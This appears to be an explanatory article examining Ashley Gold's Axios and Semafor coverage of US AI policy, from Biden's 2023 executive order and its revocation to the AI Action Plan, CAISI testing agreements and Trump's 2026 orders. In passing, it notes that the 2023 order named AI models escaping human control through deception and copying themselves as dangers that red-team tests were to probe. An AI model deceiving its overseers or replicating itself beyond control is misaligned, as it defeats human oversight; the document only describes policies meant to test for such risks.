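# Ashley Gold's coverage of White House AI policy from Biden to Trump

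## Ashley Gold's reporting and the government actions it covers

Ashley Gold is a Washington journalist who covers technology policy: what the White House, federal agencies and Congress do about the technology industry and artificial intelligence. Gold joined Axios, an online news outlet, in July 2020 and moved to Semafor, another online outlet, in 2026. During the Axios years President Joe Biden issued a broad executive order on AI safety, and President Donald Trump cancelled it and set a different policy. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. The main dates are:

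- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (the 2023 order).
- January 2025: Trump revokes the 2023 order on the 20th and on the 23rd signs Executive Order 14179 (the January 2025 order), which sets a 180-day deadline for an AI action plan.
- 23 July 2025: the Trump administration publishes the AI Action Plan, a 28-page document with more than 90 proposed federal actions.

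The transcript of the signing, Biden's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), opens with Vice President Kamala Harris, who spoke of a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect the public from potential harm and let everyone share in the benefits of AI. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his new term. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) explains that he did so through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders at once. Trump's separate AI order came three days later, in January 2025. *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, by experts and staff at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes it as a short order that introduced the administration's broad approach and directed agencies to review their related work. The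 order's 180-day period ended on 22 July, one day before the AI Action Plan appeared.

### Career and beat

Gold covered Congress before AI policy. In December 2018 The Information, a technology news site that was opening a Washington bureau, hired Gold from Politico. In their announcement, which Roush (2018) printed in *The Information hires Politico's Gold*, the editors wrote that Gold had covered congressional technology news for two and a half years, "spending much of her time on Capitol Hill". They praised scoops about technology executives' invitations to hearings, bills that mattered to the industry, and the political motives behind the backlash against "big tech". Gold had previously covered health technology policy during an earlier stint at Politico, and breaking news and politics, including the 2016 presidential election, for the BBC's Washington bureau.

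Gold started at The Information on 2 January 2019. *Ashley Gold*, a biography from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the job as covering Congress and regulators while setting up the bureau. Gold then left to freelance on technology, health care and Congress, as Talking Biz News reported, and was still freelancing when Axios made its offer. The site announced the hire on 14 July 2020 in Ahmed's *Axios hires Gold as tech policy reporter* (2020).

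At Axios, Gold became senior tech policy reporter and co-author of AI+ Government, a Friday newsletter on AI policy that she usually wrote with Maria Curi. *Mills to cover AI for Axios*, from Talking Biz News, named Gold and Curi as the two policy reporters on a team of four covering AI. Gold's author page, Axios' *Ashley Gold*, gives her beat as "the intersection of tech, AI and world governments". Stories listed there from the first five days of May 2026 cover House Foreign Affairs Committee members heading to Silicon Valley to discuss AI exports, the Trump administration considering a safety review for new AI models, and more federal testing of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

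Gold moved from Axios to Semafor in 2026, with stories at Axios as late as 5 May and a byline at Semafor by 14 September. WorldPing's *Semafor Taps Ashley Gold For Key Role Covering Technology*, a short brief on a report by the entertainment trade outlet Deadline, gives her new title as senior technology correspondent and lists AI and global politics among her subjects.

This background helps explain the coverage's strengths. Gold and Curi usually write about who wants a policy, who opposes it, which bill or order might include it and how likely it is to succeed. They write much less about technical questions, such as how a safety test works or whether it would catch a dangerous model.

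### How Axios reporters build a story

Axios writers follow a house style that the company has trademarked as "Smart Brevity". Newsletters open with a word count or a reading time, and often both. One November edition of *Axios AM* listed 1,468 words and a reading time of five and a half minutes (Allen, 2026). The AI+ Government edition of 21 November 2025 ran to 1,632 words (Axios, 2025) in five numbered sections, averaging a little over 300 words each.

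The writers break each item into blocks of a sentence or two and put a short label in front of most of them. "Driving the news" introduces the event, "Why it matters" explains why a reader should care, and "What they're saying" introduces quotations. "Yes, but" or "Reality check" introduces objections and obstacles, and "The bottom line" often closes the item.

The labels are a better guide to a line's purpose than to whether it is fact or opinion. In the same November edition, Gold reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was starting to use AI agents from the software company Salesforce. Under "Why it matters", Gold wrote that the agency was using them for the first time just when its workforce had fallen by 25%, from 100,000 to about 75,000. Both statements are factual, but placing them side by side suggests a connection between the job cuts and the software. An IRS lawyer quoted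 under "The bottom line" thought the layoffs probably had other causes.

Much of the news comes from sources Axios does not name. The lead story that day cited "two GOP aides", who had told Curi and Gold the night before that House Republican leaders were pressing ahead with a plan for preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. "Multiple sources" told Axios that a White House order on the same subject was likely to be delayed. For another story, four people familiar with the matter told Curi that White House officials were lobbying to keep restrictions on AI chip exports to China out of the annual defence bill.

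Readers cannot question an unnamed aide, and aides often have a stake in the outcome. A Republican aide who says the leadership is pressing ahead may hope to make the plan look stronger than it is. Curi and Gold addressed this by giving the number of aides and their party, which is more useful to a reader than "multiple sources". They also added a "Reality check" in which they called the effort a long shot and listed likely opponents, including the leaders of the Armed Services committees and two Republican governors.

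For an exclusive, an organisation gives a document to one reporter before releasing it to everyone else. Gold had two exclusives in that edition: the IRS announcement, and recommendations from children's safety, family and consumer groups that wanted to keep humanlike chatbots away from minors. Gold continued the practice at Semafor. In *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, Gold (2026) reported on a letter from Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, that urged Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules. House Democrats were still circulating the letter when Semafor obtained a copy.

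A document is better evidence than an anonymous remark because other people can eventually read it and compare it with the reporting. But whoever hands it over chooses the reporter and the timing, and often supplies the people to interview. The IRS item quotes only a Salesforce executive and an IRS lawyer who favoured the product, with no comment from a union, a taxpayer group or an independent specialist.

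Curi and Gold often reported stories together, which also makes credit harder to assign. In those cases, the newsletter's wording is the best guide to who did what. In the November edition, Curi and Gold shared the preemption story, and Curi reported the chip story. Gold reported the two exclusives and short items on the European Union and the Federal Trade Commission.

### Reported fact and judgement in one story

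Axios (2023) ran Curi and Gold's story on Biden's AI order at the top of its AI+ newsletter on 30 October, hours before he signed it. The reporters therefore worked from a White House fact sheet and comments by a senior administration official whom they did not name. They did not cite the order's text.

According to the fact sheet, companies developing models that posed serious risks would have to notify the government when training them. Before release, they would also have to share the results of red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm or fail. The official added that the rule would cover only future models above a certain level of computing power. Readers can check these claims against the signed order.

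Another of the official's remarks is harder to verify. The official said the administration had not told companies in advance that it planned to rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some power over private industry for national defence. Curi and Gold attributed the remark properly, but it comes from one unnamed person. The same sentence in their report adds that it "remains to be seen" how companies will react, and it is unclear whether that is the official's view or the reporters' own.

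The White House supplied some of the strongest language, including the word "aggressive" in the Axios headline *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data*. Bruce Reed, then deputy chief of staff, had called the order part of "an aggressive strategy". Axios put the word in quotation marks to show it was borrowed, but a reader skimming the headline could easily take it for the reporters' own judgment.

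In the version on its website, Axios' *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023) treats the order as a significant step for transparency. This assessment, in the "Why it matters" passage, cites nobody, so it is the reporters' own. They also wrote that the test-data requirement went further than the voluntary commitments the White House had already obtained from AI companies. That comparison is also theirs, but readers can check it by comparing the commitments with the order.

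Other journalists assessed the order differently. Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong and smart*, presented the view in Fortune that the government was for once "ahead of things". Two days later, Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, reported in Time that experts saw unanswered questions about how the order would work in practice. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023), which Gold did not write, was also more reserved. It called the approach "more carrot than stick" and noted that companies would not have to obtain licences or disclose their training data sources.

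The order would require companies to share test results with the government that they usually kept private. "Significant" therefore seems a fair description of what the government would learn, though it would be too strong for what the public would learn.

Axios labels its opinions only some of the time. In its story on the January 2025 order, Axios (2025) used the label "Our thought bubble" for a passage arguing that Trump had revoked Biden's requirements without offering an alternative. In the November 2025 item on the European Union, Gold reported that the European Commission had proposed to delay and streamline parts of its digital laws, including the AI Act. The next line added an unlabeled interpretation, that the AI safety movement was "taking another hit" from policymakers with a hands-off stance that benefits industry.

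### Orders, statutes and plans

Orders, laws and plans differ in what they can require and how easy they are to cancel, but headlines about a president's AI policy can make them sound alike.

| Instrument | What it can do | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Direct federal agencies, using powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute | The same president or a later one, with a new order; Congress, by passing a statute; a court, if the president exceeded those powers |
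| Statute (an act of Congress) | Create new duties and penalties for companies, give agencies powers and money, override state laws | Congress, by passing another statute; a court, if the statute breaches the Constitution |
| Policy plan | Set out what an administration intends to do; agencies then need orders, regulations, contracts or grants to carry it out | The administration or its successor, by changing the plan or leaving it unused |

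In his 2023 order, Biden could demand test results from private companies without a new law because Congress had passed the Defense Production Act decades earlier. Connecticut Public's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI with new 'pressure tests'* (2023) reported that this gave the White House some authority over new products, but that it still lacked enforcement power overall and its officials were leaving that to Congress. Curi and Gold similarly reported, under "Yes, but", that the administration accepted that orders could not replace legislation and was still asking Congress for a law on AI safety.

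Congress passed no such law before Biden left office, so Trump could revoke the order on his own, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted key safety and transparency requirements for developers. Axios noted that agencies had by then implemented much of the order. These accounts can both be right, because revoking an order immediately ends continuing duties, such as reporting test results, but leaves agencies' finished work in place until officials change it. In his January 2025 order, Trump therefore directed officials to review and freeze policies made under Biden's order. He also gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, 60 days to revise its memos on AI.

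For companies, a federal requirement set by executive order may last only until the next change of president. A statute would be harder to remove, because repealing it takes a majority in both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump's policy has the same weakness as Biden's, since a later president could revoke the January 2025 order and drop the AI Action Plan without a vote in Congress.

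The lack of a federal statute also leaves room for states to set their own AI rules. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order but can tell agencies to use the powers they already have. The draft order that Curi and Gold covered in November 2025 took this approach, reviving the idea of tying states' federal internet grants to their AI rules. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind a major California AI law, told Axios that Trump had "no power to issue a royal edict canceling state laws". Congress can override state laws, and with the draft order facing delay, Trump's allies in the House were trying to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation.

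## What Biden's 2023 order required and what became of it

Curi and Gold reported on 30 October 2023 that the main requirement in Biden's order was for developers of the most powerful AI systems to share test results with the government. The signed text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), differs from their account on when companies had to share the results.

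### The duty to report test results

In section 4.2, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards against those uses.

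Officials would struggle to apply that definition to a model before its training was finished, so Biden added a numerical threshold that would apply until the Commerce Department set its own. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

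Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order counted a cluster as very large if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would take about 12 days to reach the 10^26-operation threshold for a model. *What's in Biden's order — and what's not* (Heath, 2023) cited experts who expected the model threshold to exclude nearly all AI services then available.

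For a model above the threshold, the company had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters), and how it secured them
- the results of red-team tests, and what it had done to meet safety objectives.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until then, companies had to hand over test results only if they had tested for certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

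The order required companies to report red-team results "on an ongoing basis" and set no deadline tied to a model's release, though Curi and Gold had reported that the results were due before release. Since companies also had to report planned training, officials would probably have known about a model well before the public did. But a company that submitted its red-team results after launch would not clearly have broken the order.

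Biden invoked the Defense Production Act to make the reports compulsory. He did not give the Commerce Department power to block a model if the results were alarming, and Heath noted that it was unclear what the government could do in that case. The rule would have given officials a useful warning, but it was far from a licensing system.

### Watermarks, privacy, civil rights and visas

A senior official told Curi and Gold that AI policy was "like running a decathlon", because the administration could not choose just one of safety, equity and privacy. Most of the order instructs federal agencies to do things, often to study a problem or write guidance.

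Axios reported that the Commerce Department would develop guidance for watermarking AI-generated content and that agencies would use the tools to show that their own communications were authentic. The order did not require private companies to watermark anything. It gave Commerce 240 days to report on existing methods and another 180 to issue guidance, then gave the White House budget office 180 more to tell agencies how to label official content. If each office had used its full time, the last step would have come in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

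The privacy section was mainly about the government's own conduct. Biden told the budget office to examine how agencies buy and use personal information from data brokers, and the National Science Foundation to fund a research network on privacy tools. He needed Congress to limit what companies do with personal data.

The order's civil rights section also relied on guidance. The housing department had 180 days to explain how tenant-screening software could violate fair housing law. The Labor Department had a year to advise federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the Attorney General had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, parole and predictive policing.

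Biden told the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to speed up visa applications from AI specialists and make appointments easier to get. He told them only to "consider" some of the larger changes, such as letting more foreign researchers and students renew visas without leaving the country.

### How the industry reacted

Axios reported on the day of the signing that most technology groups praised the order but said its success would depend on how agencies carried it out. Linda Moore, president of the trade group TechNet, said it would "strengthen America's AI leadership" by improving the workforce, cyber defences and access to research. Carl Szabo, a vice president at NetChoice, another trade group, called the order an "AI red tape wish list" that would keep new companies out of the market and expand federal power.

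The companies themselves were less clearly split, since Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice and to groups that had welcomed the order. A company that belongs to several trade groups can support a policy in public while one of those groups fights it. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, committed the company to very little, saying that it was reviewing the order and was confident that its existing practices would fit.

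Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the think tank Center for Data Innovation, pointed out that the administration wanted standards for red-team testing and for detecting AI content, but researchers had not yet worked out reliable methods in many of those areas. That was also a problem for the main reporting duty, because test results are hard to compare when companies test differently.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objected to the threshold. Axios reported in January 2025 that the firm wanted the government to focus on harmful uses of AI and argued that a limit based on computing power would make it harder for small companies to compete with large ones. The threshold of 10^26 operations initially exempted almost every small developer, so the immediate burden was slight, but the objection would matter more as training runs grew.

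### What the revocation ended

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order in one line of his order on rescissions, section 2(ggg), according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. This also ended the reporting duty. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, named Google and OpenAI among the large laboratories that had faced the requirement, and expected Trump to put less weight on safeguards and more on speeding up development.

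The work agencies had already finished remained. A Department of Commerce summary of the order's first year listed a new AI Safety Institute, a consortium of about 280 members, and guidance and software for making AI systems safer. Agencies had also appointed chief AI officers. Axios suggested those posts might be at risk because Trump was intent on changing the federal workforce, and said it was unclear what he would do with the research and guidance. According to the Federal Register (2025), the review he ordered three days later covered all of this work.

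The day after Trump revoked the order, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, wrote to him and congressional leaders that frontier models should be tested. Alondra Nelson, who had helped write Biden's order, called a repeal with "no thoughtful replacement" self-defeating.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute outlived the order partly because the order had not created it. Gold wrote in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (5 May 2026) that a 2023 executive order "established" the institute, but the order never mentions one. Biden assigned testing guidelines and benchmarks to NIST, and the Department of Commerce then announced separately, "at the direction of President Biden", that it would set up an institute there. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive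 Leadership*, the institute's purpose was to support the department's duties under the order.

The order gave the institute its work but did not legally create it, so Trump did not close the institute by revoking the order. Its future was still in doubt, however. The 5 May story mentions "significant changes" early in Trump's term and an expectation that the institute would shift from safety to speeding up AI.

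On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

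It is hard to see which limits he was removing, because the compulsory reports had ended in January and the institute's agreements with companies were voluntary. Much of the job stayed the same. According to NIST (2025), CAISI would remain within NIST and be the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. CAISI kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

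### Mythos and the proposals of May 2026

The White House became much more interested in testing in spring 2026, after the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software with unusual speed and precision. Anthropic withheld it from the public over safety concerns. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, so officials could not treat the problem as limited to Anthropic.

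Mythos also put the administration in an awkward position because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" about two months earlier, in effect blacklisting it. Curi and Gold reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around that designation and use the company's new models.

On 4 May, Gold and Sam Sabin, Axios' cybersecurity reporter, described a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites two unnamed sources, who said the framework was fairly far along. One said work on it had begun before the release of Mythos. If that is right, Mythos did more to speed up the policy change than to cause it. A White House official dismissed talk of possible executive orders as "speculation".

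Sabin and Gold pointed out that many of the ideas under discussion had already appeared in Biden's order. Their comparison originally indicated that the government would run independent tests under the order, but it was corrected to explain that developers had to submit the results of their own tests.

Even the corrected passage is inaccurate in two ways. It says companies would submit results to CAISI before releasing a model, but the order sets no pre-release deadline and has the Secretary of Commerce collect the reports. CAISI did not have that name until 2025. The Pentagon plan also had a different purpose from Biden's rule, since it covered models that governments intended to use, while his rule covered any sufficiently large model, regardless of its customers.

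The next day, Gold reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements to let CAISI test their models before and after public release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers could supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what the underlying model can do, which matters because attackers often find ways around safeguards.

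Gold called this "a sharp change" from the White House's earlier approach. It was certainly a change in tone, and it brought in three major developers, but the method was older. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024, under Biden, and reports that CAISI had since renegotiated them to suit Trump's priorities. CAISI kept testing models throughout the Trump administration's first year, so Axios' broader account of Mythos and the White House, published the same day, went too far in saying that the administration spent that year dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" that Biden had built.

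### The dispute inside the administration

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on 6 May that the White House was studying an order that would require new models to be proved safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to approve a drug, so the comparison implied that the government could block a model's release, a power even Biden had not claimed. Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot* (2026), the AI+ Government newsletter of 8 May, cautioned that the shift was only rhetorical until the administration took concrete steps.

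Within days, Hassett's colleagues had distanced themselves from the remark, including Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. Sacks argued that the real danger was Chinese and other models, which would gain advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and that the government should use that time to strengthen its systems. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

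Officials also disagreed about whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should do the testing. Days after CAISI publicised its new agreements, its staff were told, without explanation, to take the web page down, according to one source. The White House and the Commerce Department would not comment on the record. The dispute might explain the removal, but this is unproven. One industry source thought the administration might delay further to await the outcome of Trump's coming summit in Beijing.

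### The June 2026 order

Trump signed an order on 2 June, less than two weeks after he had postponed a ceremony because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported. The text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

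1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developers choose partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

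Officials had 60 days to design the framework. On paper, the security side had won the argument over where testing belonged. Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge and gave the Commerce Department a consulting role through NIST. The order does not name CAISI.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both versions ruled out a mandatory licence or approval. News accounts, including the PBS report, said the access window came before public release, but the order counts back from release to trusted partners, which may happen earlier. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all and said such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech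 and innovation".

The table compares the duty Trump revoked with the arrangements he made in 2026.

| | 2023 order | May 2026 agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, which reports its results to the government | CAISI | Federal agencies; the NSA director decides which models are covered |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No, companies agree to take part | No, and the order rules out mandatory licensing |
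| When | Continuing reports from the planning of training onwards, with no deadline tied to release | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, influence on events, loss of human control | National security and general capabilities | Cyberattacks |

Government testers can learn more from using a model than from reading its developer's report, particularly if the developer has removed the safeguards. In that respect the 2026 arrangements are stronger than Biden's rule. They are weaker when a company does not want to cooperate, because it can decline, whereas the 2023 order required it to report. The June order is also narrower, since its definition would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

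### The testing centre since June

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". The June order left the centre out, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that it has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment.

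Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and work under its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes the objection that the White House could alter or suppress findings the industry disliked if staff answered to political officials. Others thought the move might bring the centre more influence and money.

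CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Without published results, outsiders cannot judge how thorough the tests are or whether companies act on them.

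## The AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the aim of beating China

Trump set the goal of his AI policy in a two-page order in January 2025, Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and left the details for later. He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order defines artificial intelligence but not dominance or ideological bias, and it does not mention China.

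Trump's science adviser, his national security adviser, and David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had 180 days to write an action plan. Sacks said at the signing the policy was "to make America the world capital in artificial intelligence", Axios reported.

### The end of Biden's chip export rule

The administration began changing AI policy before the plan was ready. On 8 May, Axios (2025) reported that a source had told Gold the administration would scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" that day and issue new guidance within a few months. Biden's Commerce Department had issued the rule in his last week in office. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips to stop China from obtaining them through third countries.

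The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, announced the decision on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them "second-tier status". The bureau told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. Gold had reported the decision correctly but was five days off on the date. The replacement took much longer than Gold's source expected.

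Trump's officials waited almost four months after he took office to stop enforcing the rule, and they did not repeal it, though in July he said he had done so "upon taking office". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement in 2026 at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Officials circulated a draft replacement called "AI Action Plan Implementation" in February 2026, but it disappeared from the government's tracking system the next month, Tom's Hardware reported.

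The formal repeal came in November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors. Under new restrictions issued with the repeal, companies need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Officials saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those five countries, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The administration ended Biden's worldwide system but later adopted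 a narrower version of its main idea, keeping chips from China by controlling sales to other countries.

### The Axios preview and the published plan

On 17 July, six days before the plan came out, Axios (2025) described its contents based on accounts from two people briefed on it. The story also led the next day's AI+ newsletter. The stored copies have no byline.

| | Preview | Published plan |
|---|---|---|
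| Length | 20 pages | 28 pages, 23 of them text |
| Content | Largely "messaging" and aspirations, with some requests for information and guidance | Three "pillars" (innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security) with more than 90 actions |
| Copyright | Unlikely to go far into it | No mention |
| Executive orders | Three likely: infrastructure, exports and "woke" AI | Three signed, on those subjects |
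| State AI laws | No mention | Less federal funding for some states with "burdensome" rules |
| Testing of frontier models | No mention | Government evaluations in partnership with developers |

*Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2025), published by Tech Policy Press, gives the plan's length as 28 pages, while *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (Steakin, 2025), published by ABC News, gives it as 24. The difference is smaller than it looks because the 28 pages include the cover, the table of contents and two pages at the end with no policy on them.

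"Messaging" described the plan's tone fairly but understated its content. Before publication, a White House spokesperson told Axios that the plan would be "strong, specific, and actionable" and would go beyond the details in the preview. Most of its actions name a lead agency, but many begin with verbs such as "explore" or "convene", and almost none has a deadline. At least one action was mainly symbolic. The plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guidance on AI risks. Lima-Strong found that the guidance did not mention misinformation or climate change, although it did recommend diverse teams and discuss AI's environmental impact.

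The preview was most useful on the orders, all three of which appeared as predicted. Its largest omissions were the pressure on states and the testing of frontier models, neither of which fits easily with a "hands-off" approach. By 21 July Axios was reporting that the plan would probably discourage states from regulating AI aggressively.

### How the plan would work

*Winning the Race* (White House, 2025), the full text of the plan, lists recommendations to federal agencies. Trump turned some of them into instructions by signing three executive orders the day it was published.

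Deregulation came first in the plan. The White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal rules held AI back, and the budget office would work with agencies to revise or repeal them. Officials would also review the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations, along with its past orders and settlements, and try to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That could help companies already under investigation as well as those building new products.

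The main problem for data centres was permits. In the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), Trump offered faster permitting to projects with at least $500 million in investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand. Cabinet secretaries could add others. Agencies would exempt more kinds of construction from full environmental review and make federal land available, including sites on military bases. Federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would not normally trigger an environmental review.

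A week before he left office, Biden had also ordered faster construction of data centres on federal land, but paired it with clean energy. Trump revoked that order. His own order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment among the projects it supports, but not wind or solar.

The White House wanted to promote AI exports to friendly countries and tighten export controls on rivals. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for "full-stack" packages, in which a group of companies sells a foreign buyer everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. Packages that the department selected would get priority access to federal loans, guarantees and insurance, but would still have to comply with export controls. To tighten those controls, the AI Action Plan recommends exploring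 ways to verify where advanced chips are and restricting more of the parts used in chipmaking machines. It also raises the possibility of tariffs against allies that sell China what American companies cannot.

Trump used government purchasing to influence what chatbots say. In Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he told agencies to buy only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that met two principles:

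- "Truth-seeking": the model gives truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledges uncertainty.
- "Ideological neutrality": the model does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and its developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The budget office had 120 days to write guidance, after which new contracts would include the principles. A company that broke them and failed to fix the problem would pay for the removal of its system. Suppliers could, however, meet the transparency part of the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. The guidance could also exempt national security systems, and the order states that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models sold privately.

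The White House also wanted to use federal grants to discourage state regulation. Under the plan, agencies with discretionary AI funding would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit grants if its rules might make the money less effective. The White House promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but didn't explain how officials would distinguish them from burdensome ones. Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* noted that agencies could reward or penalise states at their own discretion.

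On the day the plan was released, Axios (2025) reported that a conflict between a state law and the federal Communications Act could be grounds for denying funds. The plan does not link funding to such a conflict. It recommends that the Federal Communications Commission study whether state AI rules interfere with the commission's work, and it covers grants in a separate recommendation.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged a week later that preemption itself was "mostly in their court instead of ours", referring to Congress. Gold and Curi reported the remark in their policy newsletter (Axios, 2025).

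### The safety measures that survived

In early July Axios predicted that the plan was "sure to swerve away" from Biden's focus on government-assisted testing, but the change was smaller than that. Trump had already ended the requirement to report test results, and the plan did not restore it. But officials gave CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers would take part as partners, an approach CAISI continued in its May 2026 testing agreements.

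The White House justified these tests partly on competitive grounds. It argued that because American companies led the field, dangers in their models were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. CAISI would also examine Chinese models for hidden security weaknesses, censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

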